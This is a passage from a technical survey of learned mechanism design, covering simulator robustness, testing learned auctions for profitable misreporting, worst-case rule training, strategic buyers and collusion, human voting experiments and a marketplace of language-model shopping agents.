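One remedy is to train a rule in many simulators that differ in the things the designer is unsure about. Suppose half the simulators let the seller in the fee example trade outside the platform at a cost of 0.2, and half do not. A fee of 0.5 then earns 0.0625 on average, while a fee of 0.2 earns 0.08 in every simulator, so the program chooses 0.2. If outside trade turns out to be impossible, the platform earns 0.045 less than it would with the best fee.

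The result depends on how common each version is. If only a third of the simulators allow outside trade, a fee of 0.5 earns slightly more on average (0.083), so the program chooses it despite the risk. The designer has to set these proportions, usually with little evidence. Varying the simulators also doesn't protect against errors in features that nobody thought to vary.

Researchers have used this remedy in simulated markets by giving the sellers in the display market two possible costs or by sometimes scoring a rule at random prices. Elsewhere, they often fit a group of models to the same data and treat differences between the models' predictions as a warning. This takes more computation, and the models can all be wrong in the same way. Models fitted to the courier records, however many there are, might all wrongly predict that allowances drive couriers away.

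### Keeping some simulators for testing

A designer can also set some simulators aside and use them only to test the finished rule. Shi and colleagues did this with simulators built from later data and found how quickly a policy's advantage faded. The test will miss any error that the held-out simulators share with the training ones. If they also lack outside trade, for example, a fee of 0.5 will pass in all of them. And if the designer tests 100 rules on the held-out simulators and keeps the best, they no longer provide an independent test, because they were used to choose the rule.

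Even a useful simulator can greatly exaggerate gains. The one in *ProfiLLM* replays five full days of orders and driver availability in each city and matches drivers with passengers every two seconds, as the real system does. It ranked the dispatch methods in the right order but overstated the gains by a factor of about eight or nine. That is accurate enough for choosing the better of two methods, but not for deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost, because a simulated gain of 4% might be a real gain of 0.5%. Ranking a few existing methods correctly also does not show that a simulator will be accurate for a new rule that a program has fitted to it over millions of steps.

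### Simpler rules, and rules close to the data

A search over a smaller set of rules has fewer simulator errors to exploit. This is one argument for the tuned display rule, which has only two numbers to set. Using a simple rule gives up the difference between the best simple rule and the best complicated one, which in the display market was 0.019 of consumer surplus per consumer. But simplicity does not help when an error affects simple rules too. In the fee example, the designer had only one number to choose and still picked the worst fee.

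It may help more to limit how far a rule can move from what the data cover, as Shi and colleagues did with their penalty on unusual rankings. They did not have the old ranking policy itself, so they could not measure how far a new one departed from it. However, the actions in their records, which are lists of numbers that control the ranking, were mostly small. They therefore reduced the reward for large ones:

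adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(size of action − μ, 0))

With ρ set to 1 and μ to 0.01, an action of size 1.01 earns half its normal reward. On the real site, policies trained with this penalty always led to more sales than policies trained without it, both in the number of goods and in their total value.

This is some of the best evidence for any of these remedies, because the comparison took place on a live market and changed only the penalty. The measure is crude, though, because a small action can be unlike anything in the records and a large one can be familiar. Caution also limits what the platform can gain, since, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a policy similar to the old one brings little improvement. In the basic fee example, a platform that has only charged fees of up to 0.2 and refuses to exceed them will earn at most 0.08, about a third less than it would with the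 best fee.

### Training the simulator against the rules that would exploit it

Dann and colleagues propose changing how the simulator itself learns. Simulators usually learn to predict the recorded data as accurately as possible on average. Dann and colleagues instead want to minimise the largest error in the value of any policy:

min over simulators of [ max over policies of | true value − simulated value | ]

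This is a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. This largest error is the e in the 2e bound, so a simulator that keeps it small is safe to optimise against. The simulator can ignore details that don't affect any policy's value, such as static on a television in the background of a robot's camera image.

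Comparing every policy directly would take too much computation, so the practical method works in rounds:

1. A network called a critic learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which shows where the simulator is inaccurate.
2. A second program learns a policy that seeks out those situations in the real environment, with the simulator's error as its reward.
3. The simulator trains on the new data, and the next round begins.

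Dann and colleagues prove that the largest total error such a policy can collect limits the simulator's error in estimating any policy's value. The limit also depends on how sharply values change between similar situations.

The tests used simulated robots and similar control problems. In five tasks, the starting data had few examples of the situations where accurate prediction is hardest, such as a foot hitting the ground. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. It also reduced the average error in four tasks. In the fifth, a swinging pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

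A second experiment tested whether this leads to better policies. Two methods each built a simulator from a million steps in the true environment, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. Policies trained with the new method's simulator came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those that used a simulator trained in the ordinary way, on data from a reward-seeking program, failed in three.

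This method would be hard to use in a marketplace. Its guarantee requires data from the situations that an exploiting policy would visit. If such a policy would spend half its time in a situation that makes up one in a thousand records, the guaranteed limit on the error is at least 500 times the average error in the data. If the records never include that situation, there is no guarantee. To collect the missing data, a platform would have to try out on real buyers and sellers the rules about which its simulator is most wrong. The theory also assumes an environment that responds the same way each time, whereas sellers learn and change their behaviour. Dann and colleagues did not test the method on a market.

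Chen and colleagues tried a related idea on a food-delivery platform. Their method also uses a hypothetical policy that makes the model's predictions as bad as possible, but it needs no new data. It gives more weight to existing records where a network can distinguish the model's output from the real outcome, and to situations that are hard to predict. The resulting model correctly learned that higher allowances bring more couriers, and its predictions fit data from randomised trials better than the ordinary model's did.

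They then used the model to choose allowances and compared these with the managers' choices in live tests in six cities. The share of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes rose in all six, by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but the tests did not include allowances chosen with another corrected model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the adversarial training.

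The method still needs some variation in the records. Its derivation assumes that every action has some chance of occurring in every situation, which would not be true if managers followed a strict formula. In artificial tests with very little variation, it still got the direction of the effect right, while most of the other methods got it backwards. It did not stop errors from building up over time. In robot simulations of 1,000 steps, none of the models compared, including this one, produced a reasonable policy, so the researchers had to shorten the simulations to between 10 and 40 steps. A platform would need a much longer forecast to predict how sellers will behave after months under a new rule.

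## Testing a rule against participants who try to exploit it

Simulated participants do what they learned in training, which may not be the most profitable strategy. Real participants have more time and more reason to look for a better one. A designer can prepare for this by searching for ways to exploit the finished rule.

### What a failed search shows

The quantity to search for is the deviation gain, which can be written as:

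gainᵢ = max over s′ᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is participant i's payoff, sᵢ is its current behaviour, s′ᵢ is an alternative and s₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. If participants submit reports under the rule, sᵢ is the honest report and s′ᵢ is a false one.

Suppose the highest bidder in an auction pays their own bid. You value the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins but leaves you no better off, while a bid just above 7 leaves you almost 3 better off, so your deviation gain is about 3. A tester who tries only a bid of 8 finds a gain of 2, and one who tries only a bid of 5 finds none. Finding a profitable lie proves that participants can gain at least that much by manipulating the auction, but a tester who finds none may have missed one.

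Automated searches often fail this way. Most use gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the bid a little in whichever direction raises the payoff. From a bid of 5, small changes make no difference because the bidder still loses, so the search stops there with no gain. If the starting bid is random between 0 and 10, one attempt has a 30% chance of finding the profitable lie, and ten attempts have a 97% chance.

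### Learned auctions that looked truthful

Dütting, Feng and colleagues introduced RegretNet, a neural network that runs auctions, in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). It takes everyone's bids for every item and outputs who gets what and what they pay. During training, a gradient search looks for profitable lies, and the program adjusts the network to minimise

−revenue + Σ λᵢgᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ gᵢ)²

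where gᵢ is bidder i's estimated deviation gain. The weights λᵢ rise for as long as lying pays. To test the finished auctions, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of bidder values. For each bidder they started the search from 1,000 random bids and took 2,000 steps from each. In the small auctions, the average estimated gain was below 0.001.

Even a small gain from lying can distort a comparison of revenue. With one bidder and two items worth between 0 and 1 each, RegretNet earned 0.554, while the best truthful auction earns 0.550. RegretNet could exceed that limit only because the bidder could still gain slightly by lying, yet its revenue was calculated as if the bidder were honest.

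Later networks reported higher revenue, but some of their designers searched less thoroughly for lies. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested several of them again with a stronger search. These are the average gains for three bidders and ten items:

| Network | Original search | Gain it found | Gain found by the stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
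| RegretNet | 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 300 starts, 300 steps | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 1 start, 1,000 steps | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretFormer's revenue was 6.18, compared with 5.54 for RegretNet. RegretFormer's bidders had so much to gain from lying that its revenue from honest bids is a poor guide to what it would earn in practice.

A bidder with 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items can choose from 10³⁰ combinations, too many to test every lie. You et al. first change the bid for one item at a time, which takes only 10,000 trials, and then start a gradient search from the best results. The gain from the most profitable single change is a lower bound on the most a bidder can gain by lying. For ALGnet this bound was 0.0022, so the original estimate of 0.0016 was too low. With five bidders, an ordinary search took 217 hours to find a gain of 0.00524,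 while the new one found 0.00525 in 1.2 hours. The new search came very close to the true maximum in auctions small enough to check exhaustively, but its results for large auctions are only lower bounds.

### What an exact certificate costs

A certificate is a proof that no lie gains more than a stated amount. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives such proofs for modified versions of RegretNet. It replaces the network's curved functions with ones made of straight pieces, so the whole network can be written as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then find the most profitable lie and prove that no other lie gains more.

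The average gain from ordinary search was 53% to 84% of the average certified gain, depending on the network. Most of the certified gains were small, averaging less than 1% of the most a bidder could earn in the one- and two-bidder auctions with two items. But a few sets of values allowed gains of about 0.1, or 5% of that maximum.

The certificates have three costs:

- Solving the integer program takes time. The average ranged from 0.03 seconds per bidder and set of values in the easiest case to 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. At the slower speed, checking one bidder at 250 sets of values takes 11 hours.
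- The network has to suit the solver. The modified networks performed worse than the original RegretNet, although Curry and colleagues could not tell whether the changes or the tuning caused this. The versions that were fastest to check also gave up the guarantee that honest bidders never pay more than their items are worth to them, and about 5% of cases broke it by tiny amounts.
- Each certificate covers only one set of values. If none of 1,000 random sets allows a gain above 0.1, up to 0.3% of all sets still could, at 95% confidence.

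Verification is also slow in more recent work. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), verifying a group of ten learned auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), which studies programs that bid on people's behalf, proves that deciding whether such a mechanism is exactly truthful is coNP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every mechanism as mechanisms grow. The paper instead uses samples to estimate an upper limit on the gain from misreporting, with a stated probability of being right. Exact checks are easy only when participants have few options. Gerstgrasser and colleagues could check every alternative in their market with buyer messages because each buyer had only two labels to choose from.

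A designer can also build the rule so that lying never helps. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, then picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their own bid. A lie cannot change the menu, so it cannot get the bidder a better option. Two bidders may choose the same item, however, so after training, integer programs raise prices until these clashes disappear at every point on a grid of possible values, with a safety margin for the values in between.

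This guarantee also requires more computation and may reduce revenue. With two bidders and two items, each integer program originally needed about 549,000 yes-or-no variables, which shortcuts cut to 28 on average. GemNet's revenue in the same auction is 0.878 in the results table but 0.8979 in the text, compared with 0.908 for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. Given the tests by You and colleagues, it is unclear how much of that lead would remain if bidders lied. GemNet's 0.878 also equals the revenue originally reported for RegretNet in this auction.

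### Building up a set of strategies

If a rule does not ask for reports, a tester also has to work out how participants will normally behave. Empirical game analysis does this by simulation. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of such work, much of it on auctions and markets. One widely used version, called policy-space response oracles, trains new strategies as it goes. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

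1. Simulate every combination of the strategies in a small starting set and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game in that table.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy that earns as much as possible when the others play this equilibrium.
4. If the new strategy earns more than the equilibrium does, add it to the set and start again.

Suppose two sellers under the tuned display rule each have a cost of 1.0, every strategy is a constant price, and the tester begins with only one price, 1.55. Undercutting is profitable until the price reaches 1.314, so the procedure adds 1.471, 1.393 and 1.314 in turn, then stops. A tester who stopped before training any new strategies would have measured a deviation gain of zero instead of 0.167 and concluded that sellers would stay at 1.55. Wellman and colleagues point out that the measured gain for a given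 pattern of behaviour can never fall when the set of strategies grows, so a small set can make behaviour look more stable than it is. This example also leaves out strategies that depend on past prices, and sellers using them might still collude at a price above 1.314.

Random variation in the simulations can also produce false equilibria. In 100 randomly generated auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria with 100 simulations per combination of strategies, and steadily fewer as they raised the number to 1,000. Suppose three participants each have three strategies, and payoffs range from 0 to 1. Estimating every payoff to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 simulations of each of the 27 combinations, according to one of the standard formulas in the survey. The measured deviation gains are then within 0.1 of the true ones. One simulation of a supply-chain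 game in the survey took seven hours of processor time. At that speed, simulating all 27 combinations would take about 35 years of processor time.

The tester also has to choose which behaviour to train new strategies against. Training against an equal mixture of all strategies found so far, instead of an equilibrium, gives an older method called fictitious play (*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, 2023). Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that comparisons between such choices depend heavily on how researchers measure success. Step 3 is a search, so failing to train a better strategy is weak evidence that none exists.

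### When participants could settle in more than one way

Even if no participant can gain by deviating, participants might have settled on a different equilibrium that is worse for the platform. Suppose two sellers each decide whether to invest in fast delivery. If both invest, each earns 3. A seller who doesn't invest always earns 2, and one who invests alone earns 0. Both investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing. The platform earns 10 if both invest and 1 if neither does.

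If the simulated sellers happen to invest together, this rule scores 10 in the simulator. Under a second rule, the platform pays 2.5 to each seller who invests. Investing is then each seller's best choice whatever the other does, so the platform always earns 5 after paying both. A designer who ran one simulation of each rule could easily choose the first without noticing that the platform might earn only 1 under it.

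Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, train rules for the worst plausible outcome:

max over rules r of [ min over behaviours x in X(r) of u₀(r, x) ]

Here u₀ is the designer's payoff, and X(r) is the set of approximate coarse correlated equilibria, in which no participant can gain more than ε by switching to one fixed action. The tolerance ε allows for participants who make small mistakes or whose goals differ slightly from those in the simulator.

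Finding the worst behaviour in this set is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fast method can come within a known factor of it in "smooth" games, which limit how much participants' choices can affect one another. In a standard model of traffic congestion, for example, the method finds behaviour at least 40% as harmful as the worst case, apart from a small error. For larger simulations they use ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not have this guarantee, and train each participant on a mixed reward:

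(λᵢuᵢ − u₀) / (1 + λᵢ)

Participant i gives 90% of the weight to its own payoff and 10% to harming the designer when λᵢ = 9, and equal weight to each when λᵢ = 1. The program adjusts λᵢ during training to keep the participant's estimated deviation gain near ε. The designer then trains the rule against the resulting behaviour, which harms the designer but reduces the participants' own payoffs only slightly.

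### A tax trained for difficult taxpayers

Zhao and colleagues tested this method in the AI Economist's simulated economy. They trained a robust tax on the same population as the original learned tax, then tested both on taxpayers whose risk aversion was higher or lower, or who behaved more randomly. A more risk-averse taxpayer gets less value from extra income. The table shows social welfare, measured as equality times total income.

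| Tax | Training population (risk aversion 0.23) | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | More random | Much more random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| Federal-style | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust tax | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

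The AI Economist's tax did slightly better than the Saez tax on the population it was trained on. When taxpayers were modestly more risk-averse, it did 35% worse than the Saez tax and worse than no tax at all. With these taxpayers, the robust tax did a third better than the AI Economist's but still fell well short of the Saez tax.

Zhao and colleagues write that the robust tax performs "within standard error" of the best method on every type of taxpayer. Their table supports this only for the training population, where the robust tax scored 375 ± 9 and the best method scored 386 ± 2. With the most risk-averse taxpayers, the scores were 164 ± 9 and 189 ± 1. The robust tax also trailed versions of the AI Economist trained on less risk-averse taxpayers, scoring 646 against 683 at a risk aversion of 0.11 and 514 against 543 at 0.19. These last two losses matter less, because a designer who doesn't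 know the population in advance could not have picked those versions.

The paper's abstract also reports a 15% improvement in welfare "even when facing previously unseen" taxpayers. That figure matches the gain over no tax on the training population, where welfare rose from 326 to 375. On the other populations, the gain ranged from 1% to 23%.

Among the five taxes in the table, the hand-designed Saez formula was arguably the most reliable. It was never more than 8% below the best of the five, while the robust tax was once 13% below. But the robust tax had the highest score, or came within a point of it, on three of the five new populations. The robust tax is a clear improvement on the AI Economist's original tax, but not clearly better than the Saez formula.

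The tolerance in this experiment, ε, is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues set it to −30, although a true deviation gain can't be negative. A limited search can produce negative estimates of that gain, so ε worked as a tuning parameter rather than a limit on what taxpayers would give up.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Preparing for the worst case can mean giving up a good rule because of an outcome that rarely happens. In the delivery example, the first rule earns more on average if the sellers invest together more than four times in nine. A platform with years of evidence that its sellers coordinate well would be right to choose the first rule.

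In reply, a harmful response is not necessarily an unlikely one. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the participant barely cares which action it takes:

| Designer's rule | Participant's choice | Designer's payoff | Participant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 100 | 100 |
| A | Right | 50 | 99 |
| B | Left | 99 | 100 |
| B | Right | 99 | 99 |

A designer who assumes the participant is perfectly rational chooses rule A and expects a payoff of 100. If the participant picks "right", its own payoff falls by only 1, but the designer's falls by 50. Rule B gives the designer 99 whatever the participant picks, so it is better on average if the participant would pick "right" under rule A more than 2% of the time.

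The tolerance ε determines how pessimistic the method is. A large tolerance prepares the rule for participants who sacrifice a lot to hurt the platform, which few businesses would do. In the tax experiment, robustness lowered welfare on the training population by about 3%. In a separate test on randomly generated games with four players, including the leader, it did not seem to lower the leader's score. Leaders trained with a large tolerance scored 221 against ordinary participants, compared with 104 for leaders trained in the usual way. These results are noisy, with standard errors of 81 and 51, and the researchers kept only the best ten of 20 training runs for each method.

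A designer who finds the worst case too strict as a training goal can still use it as a test. If two rules have similar average scores and one does far worse against nearly rational participants, the other is the safer choice.

### Platforms that keep learning

The tests so far keep the rule fixed. Many platforms keep adjusting their rules in response to participants' behavior, which gives participants a reason to act in ways that mislead the platform.

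Suppose a platform offers a buyer one unit in each of two rounds. It starts at a price of 0.8, keeps that price if the buyer accepts and lowers it to 0.4 if the buyer refuses. The buyer values each unit at 1 and weights the second round by w relative to the first.

| Buyer's plan | Payoff in the first round | Payoff in the second round | Total with w = 0.9 | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
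| Accept both times | 0.2 | 0.2w | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Refuse, then accept | 0 | 0.6w | 0.54 | 0.4 |

Refusing first is better if 0.6w > 0.2 + 0.2w, or w > 0.5. If the lower price lasted forever, a weight of just over one-third per round would be enough. Lowering the price makes sense if the buyer values the unit at only 0.5, but the platform can't tell from a single refusal which kind of buyer it is facing.

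Auctions that are truthful in each round can have the same problem. Suppose you value an item at 10, the best rival bid is 7, and the platform runs a second-price auction in two rounds, setting your reserve price in the second round at 90% of your first bid. If you bid 10 in the first round, you pay 7, but your reserve price is then 9, so you pay 9 in the second round. If you first bid 7.5, you still win and pay 7, and your reserve price is only 6.75, so you pay 7 again. Underbidding in the first round therefore saves you 2 overall. A test of each auction separately would find a deviation gain of zero, so the tester has to include the platform's updates in the simulation and count the participant's payoff over all rounds.

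*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem for a seller who repeatedly posts prices to one buyer, who knows how the seller learns. The seller's loss is the difference between its revenue and what an honest buyer would have paid. If the buyer cares less about later rounds than earlier ones, the seller can make the average loss per round shrink towards zero. If the buyer values all rounds equally, no learning method can do this, because the buyer can always hold out for a better price.

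One defence is to require several refusals in a row before lowering the price. Suppose the platform lowers its price permanently from 0.8 to 0.4 only after n consecutive refusals. The buyer gives up 0.2 in each of those rounds and then saves 0.4 in every later round, so pretending is worthwhile only if wⁿ is greater than one-third. With w = 0.9, the platform must require at least eleven refusals to deter it. But a buyer who really values the unit at 0.5 then has to go without it for eleven rounds.

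Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) used the idea of repeating a refused price in *Optimal Regret Minimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, and greatly reduced the seller's guaranteed maximum loss. Drutsa (2017) reduced it further in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers*, so that the total loss over T rounds grows only like log log T. Both results assume that the buyer's value never changes and that the buyer is less patient than the seller, but an advertiser with a long-term budget may be almost as patient as the platform.

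### False accounts and collusion

Another defence is to set each buyer's price using only other buyers' behaviour, so that buyers cannot lower their own prices by refusing offers. This needs many similar buyers, and the Baidu keywords with three or fewer major advertisers had too few. It also fails if one buyer can open two accounts, refuse offers on the first and buy more cheaply on the second.

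False accounts can make lying profitable even in a truthful auction, where a bidder with one account cannot gain by lying. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a truthful auction that extends the second-price auction to several items, chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the others. Suppose a rival bids 10 for a pair of items and nothing for either one alone, and you value the pair at 3. You could open two accounts and bid 10 for a different item from each. These bids total 20, so you win both items. Each account pays nothing, because the best total for everyone else is 10 with or without it. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara analysed this kind of fraud in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004).

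Two separate bidders could do the same thing by agreement. Collusion is even simpler in a second-price auction for one item. If the two bidders value it at 10 and 7, the winner normally pays 7. If the second bidder stays out, the winner pays nothing, and the two can share the 7 they save. Each bidder's deviation gain is still zero, because neither could gain by deviating alone. GemNet's guarantee also covers only one bidder acting alone in a single auction. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that a learned mechanism may stop being truthful when participants can deviate in ways not covered in training.

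A tester can look for these weaknesses by letting one learning program control several accounts and rewarding it for their combined profit. This makes the search much larger. A market with 200 sellers has 19,900 possible pairs, and each pair has far more joint strategies than a single seller does.

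## Tests with people, language-model agents and live markets

A program that searches for exploits finds only the kinds of strategy its designer built it to look for. People and language models have their own habits and ways of reasoning, so they may respond to a rule in ways that no simulated participant has learned. In a live market, real money is also at stake, and participants respond over months or years.

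### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at DeepMind trained a rule to be popular and then let people vote on it. As in the game described earlier, four players pay into a shared pool that the rule divides, but here they can start with different amounts. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, from 2 to 10.

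The team compared the learned rule with three hand-designed ones. Suppose the first player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute all of them. The pool grows by 60%, from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | What a player's payout depends on | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
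| Libertarian | Coins paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back 0.4 of every coin they pay in, and people contributed less as the rounds went on. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin paid in, so contributions rose, but it preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule can return less to the richer player than they paid in. Under it, poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while richer players did not increase their contributions.

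To train a rule, the team needed simulated players. It recorded about 4,000 people playing under various rules, then trained neural networks to predict a player's next contribution from everyone's coins, contributions and payouts so far. In these pilot games, votes depended mostly on a player's payouts relative to the coins they received. The simulated players therefore voted by a formula:

probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

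Here r_A is the player's payout under rule A divided by their coins for the round, summed over all rounds, and r_B is the same sum for rule B. A player whose r_A is 1 higher than their r_B votes for rule A 80% of the time.

According to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), each of 10,000 training updates simulated 512 pairs of games. The rule being trained governed one game in each pair, and the liberal egalitarian rule governed the other. The program then adjusted the rule being trained to win more of the 2,048 simulated votes. The team chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it had won a tournament between many mixtures of the three hand-designed principles, also run with simulated players.

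The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It uses only data from the current round, so the team could plot it.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted between them. The votes set the probability that each rule would apply to four further paid rounds, so players had a reason to vote for the rule they preferred. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8.

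| Rival | Share of votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The most important comparison is with the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest hand-designed rival, and the learned rule's lead over it is small. In the most unequal groups, the learned rule got 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half. The statistics are sounder than those for the first batch of the AI Economist's experiment with people, because the team accounted for the shared experience of the four players in each group.

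The human referees were 61 former players who earned £2 per vote. They had about an hour of practice, far less than the program had. They were more reluctant than the learned rule to withhold money from the richer player, and they rewarded generous poorer players too little.

A rule that maximises votes can neglect a minority. In most games, three of the four players started with fewer coins than the fourth, so a rule could win by serving only those three. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

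### Imitated players and self-interested ones

The team trained one of the rival rules in the table in the same way, but on simulated players that adjusted their contributions to increase their own earnings instead of imitating people. This rule is directly relevant to building a simulator because most simulated marketplaces use self-interested participants like these.

When players started with equal coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular. When they started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the pool to the three poorer players. Real players with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players.

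This is good evidence that the choice of simulated participant can determine whether the resulting rule works for people. It doesn't show that self-interest was the wrong assumption, because a self-interested player who gets little back should also stop contributing. The simulated players moved towards higher earnings in small steps over ten rounds, so the rule may have worked on them because they learned slowly. A better model of self-interested players might have predicted the collapse.

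### Managing a shared resource

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which each round affects the next. A pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each round the rule hands out units to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. If the rule hands out everything and players return 71% of it, the pool stays full and the group earns about 57 units a round. If they return half, the pool shrinks by 30% a round.

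The hand-designed rules divide the whole pool equally, in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, or by a mixture of the two. Equal shares usually led to rapid collapse. Proportional shares kept more games going, but a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing from then on and could never rejoin. None of the 40 groups under the proportional rule still had all four players after 40 rounds.

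The researchers again trained a rule on networks that imitated people, this time to maximise the group's total earnings. With new players, total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the hand-designed ones, and were divided more equally. The trained rule shared the pool more evenly when it was large. It excluded players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

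From this behaviour the researchers built a rule that they could explain. If the pool holds R units, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of everything returned last round), with w = (R/200)²²

With 200 units in the pool, w is 1 and everyone gets 50. With 190, w is 0.32 and a player who returned nothing gets about 15. With 180, that player gets about 4. The players who return most therefore help the pool recover, and once it has recovered, the excluded players receive enough to take part properly.

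In the second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned one, and their earnings were more equal. Under a new learned rule, trained on data from 453 more groups, players then earned somewhat more than under the simple rule, but less equally. Simplification worked much better here than in the AI Economist, whose simplified taxes lost most of the gain. This suggests that the simulator and the learned rule can help discover a principle, even if the platform then uses a formula.

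Players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. However, the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but told players under the learned rule only what it aimed to achieve, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

The simulated players predicted these results closely, even for the simple rule, which was absent from their training data. They were far more accurate than the ride-hailing simulator that overstated gains eight- or ninefold. But the game is much easier to imitate than a market, because its players have one decision to make and the records contain everything they could see and do.

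### What volunteers can learn in half an hour

Ten rounds give people little time to find a weakness in a rule. Koster and colleagues partly addressed this in a fourth experiment, in which groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned rule but fell under the proportional rule. More experience therefore made the learned rule work better, at least over about 80 rounds.

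This is still a mild test, because the players were strangers who could not talk, open a second account or exchange information with earlier groups, and they earned about £15 an hour. A merchant whose income depends on a ranking can experiment for months, buy advice from other merchants and pay someone to fake sales. Researchers could look for such behaviour in the laboratory by letting players communicate, giving them the simulator to practise on and paying a prize for the most profitable exploit.

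In their review of this line of work, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) state that neither the learned rules nor the process of learning them is guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour. Someone could probably train a participant to disrupt the redistribution rule. People who know that a company will train its next rule on their behaviour could also act differently now to influence that rule, as the buyer who refuses a fair price does.

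Training a network to imitate people also requires records of how they behave under good rules, but the designer needs the network to find those rules. One method the review describes starts from a random rule and alternates between recording people's behaviour and retraining. After about seven cycles, it found a rule more popular than strong hand-designed ones. Even then, networks trained on past behaviour cannot predict a sudden shift of the whole group, such as the jump in telephone ownership once enough people had telephones. Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that such rules are not ready for real-world use, especially in sensitive areas such as the redistribution of wealth.

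### Markets of language-model agents

Language-model agents can take part in tests for longer than volunteers, at any hour and with the same instructions each time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. People designed all the market's rules, and the experiments involved no training.

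Each customer wants particular items and amenities, and gets value only from a purchase that includes all of them. That value is twice the average price of the items. If the average price is $10, a $9 order that meets every requirement leaves the customer $11 better off, while a $9 order from a restaurant without the required parking leaves them $9 worse off.

When the platform gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but they did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Customers' benefit also fell as the number of results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

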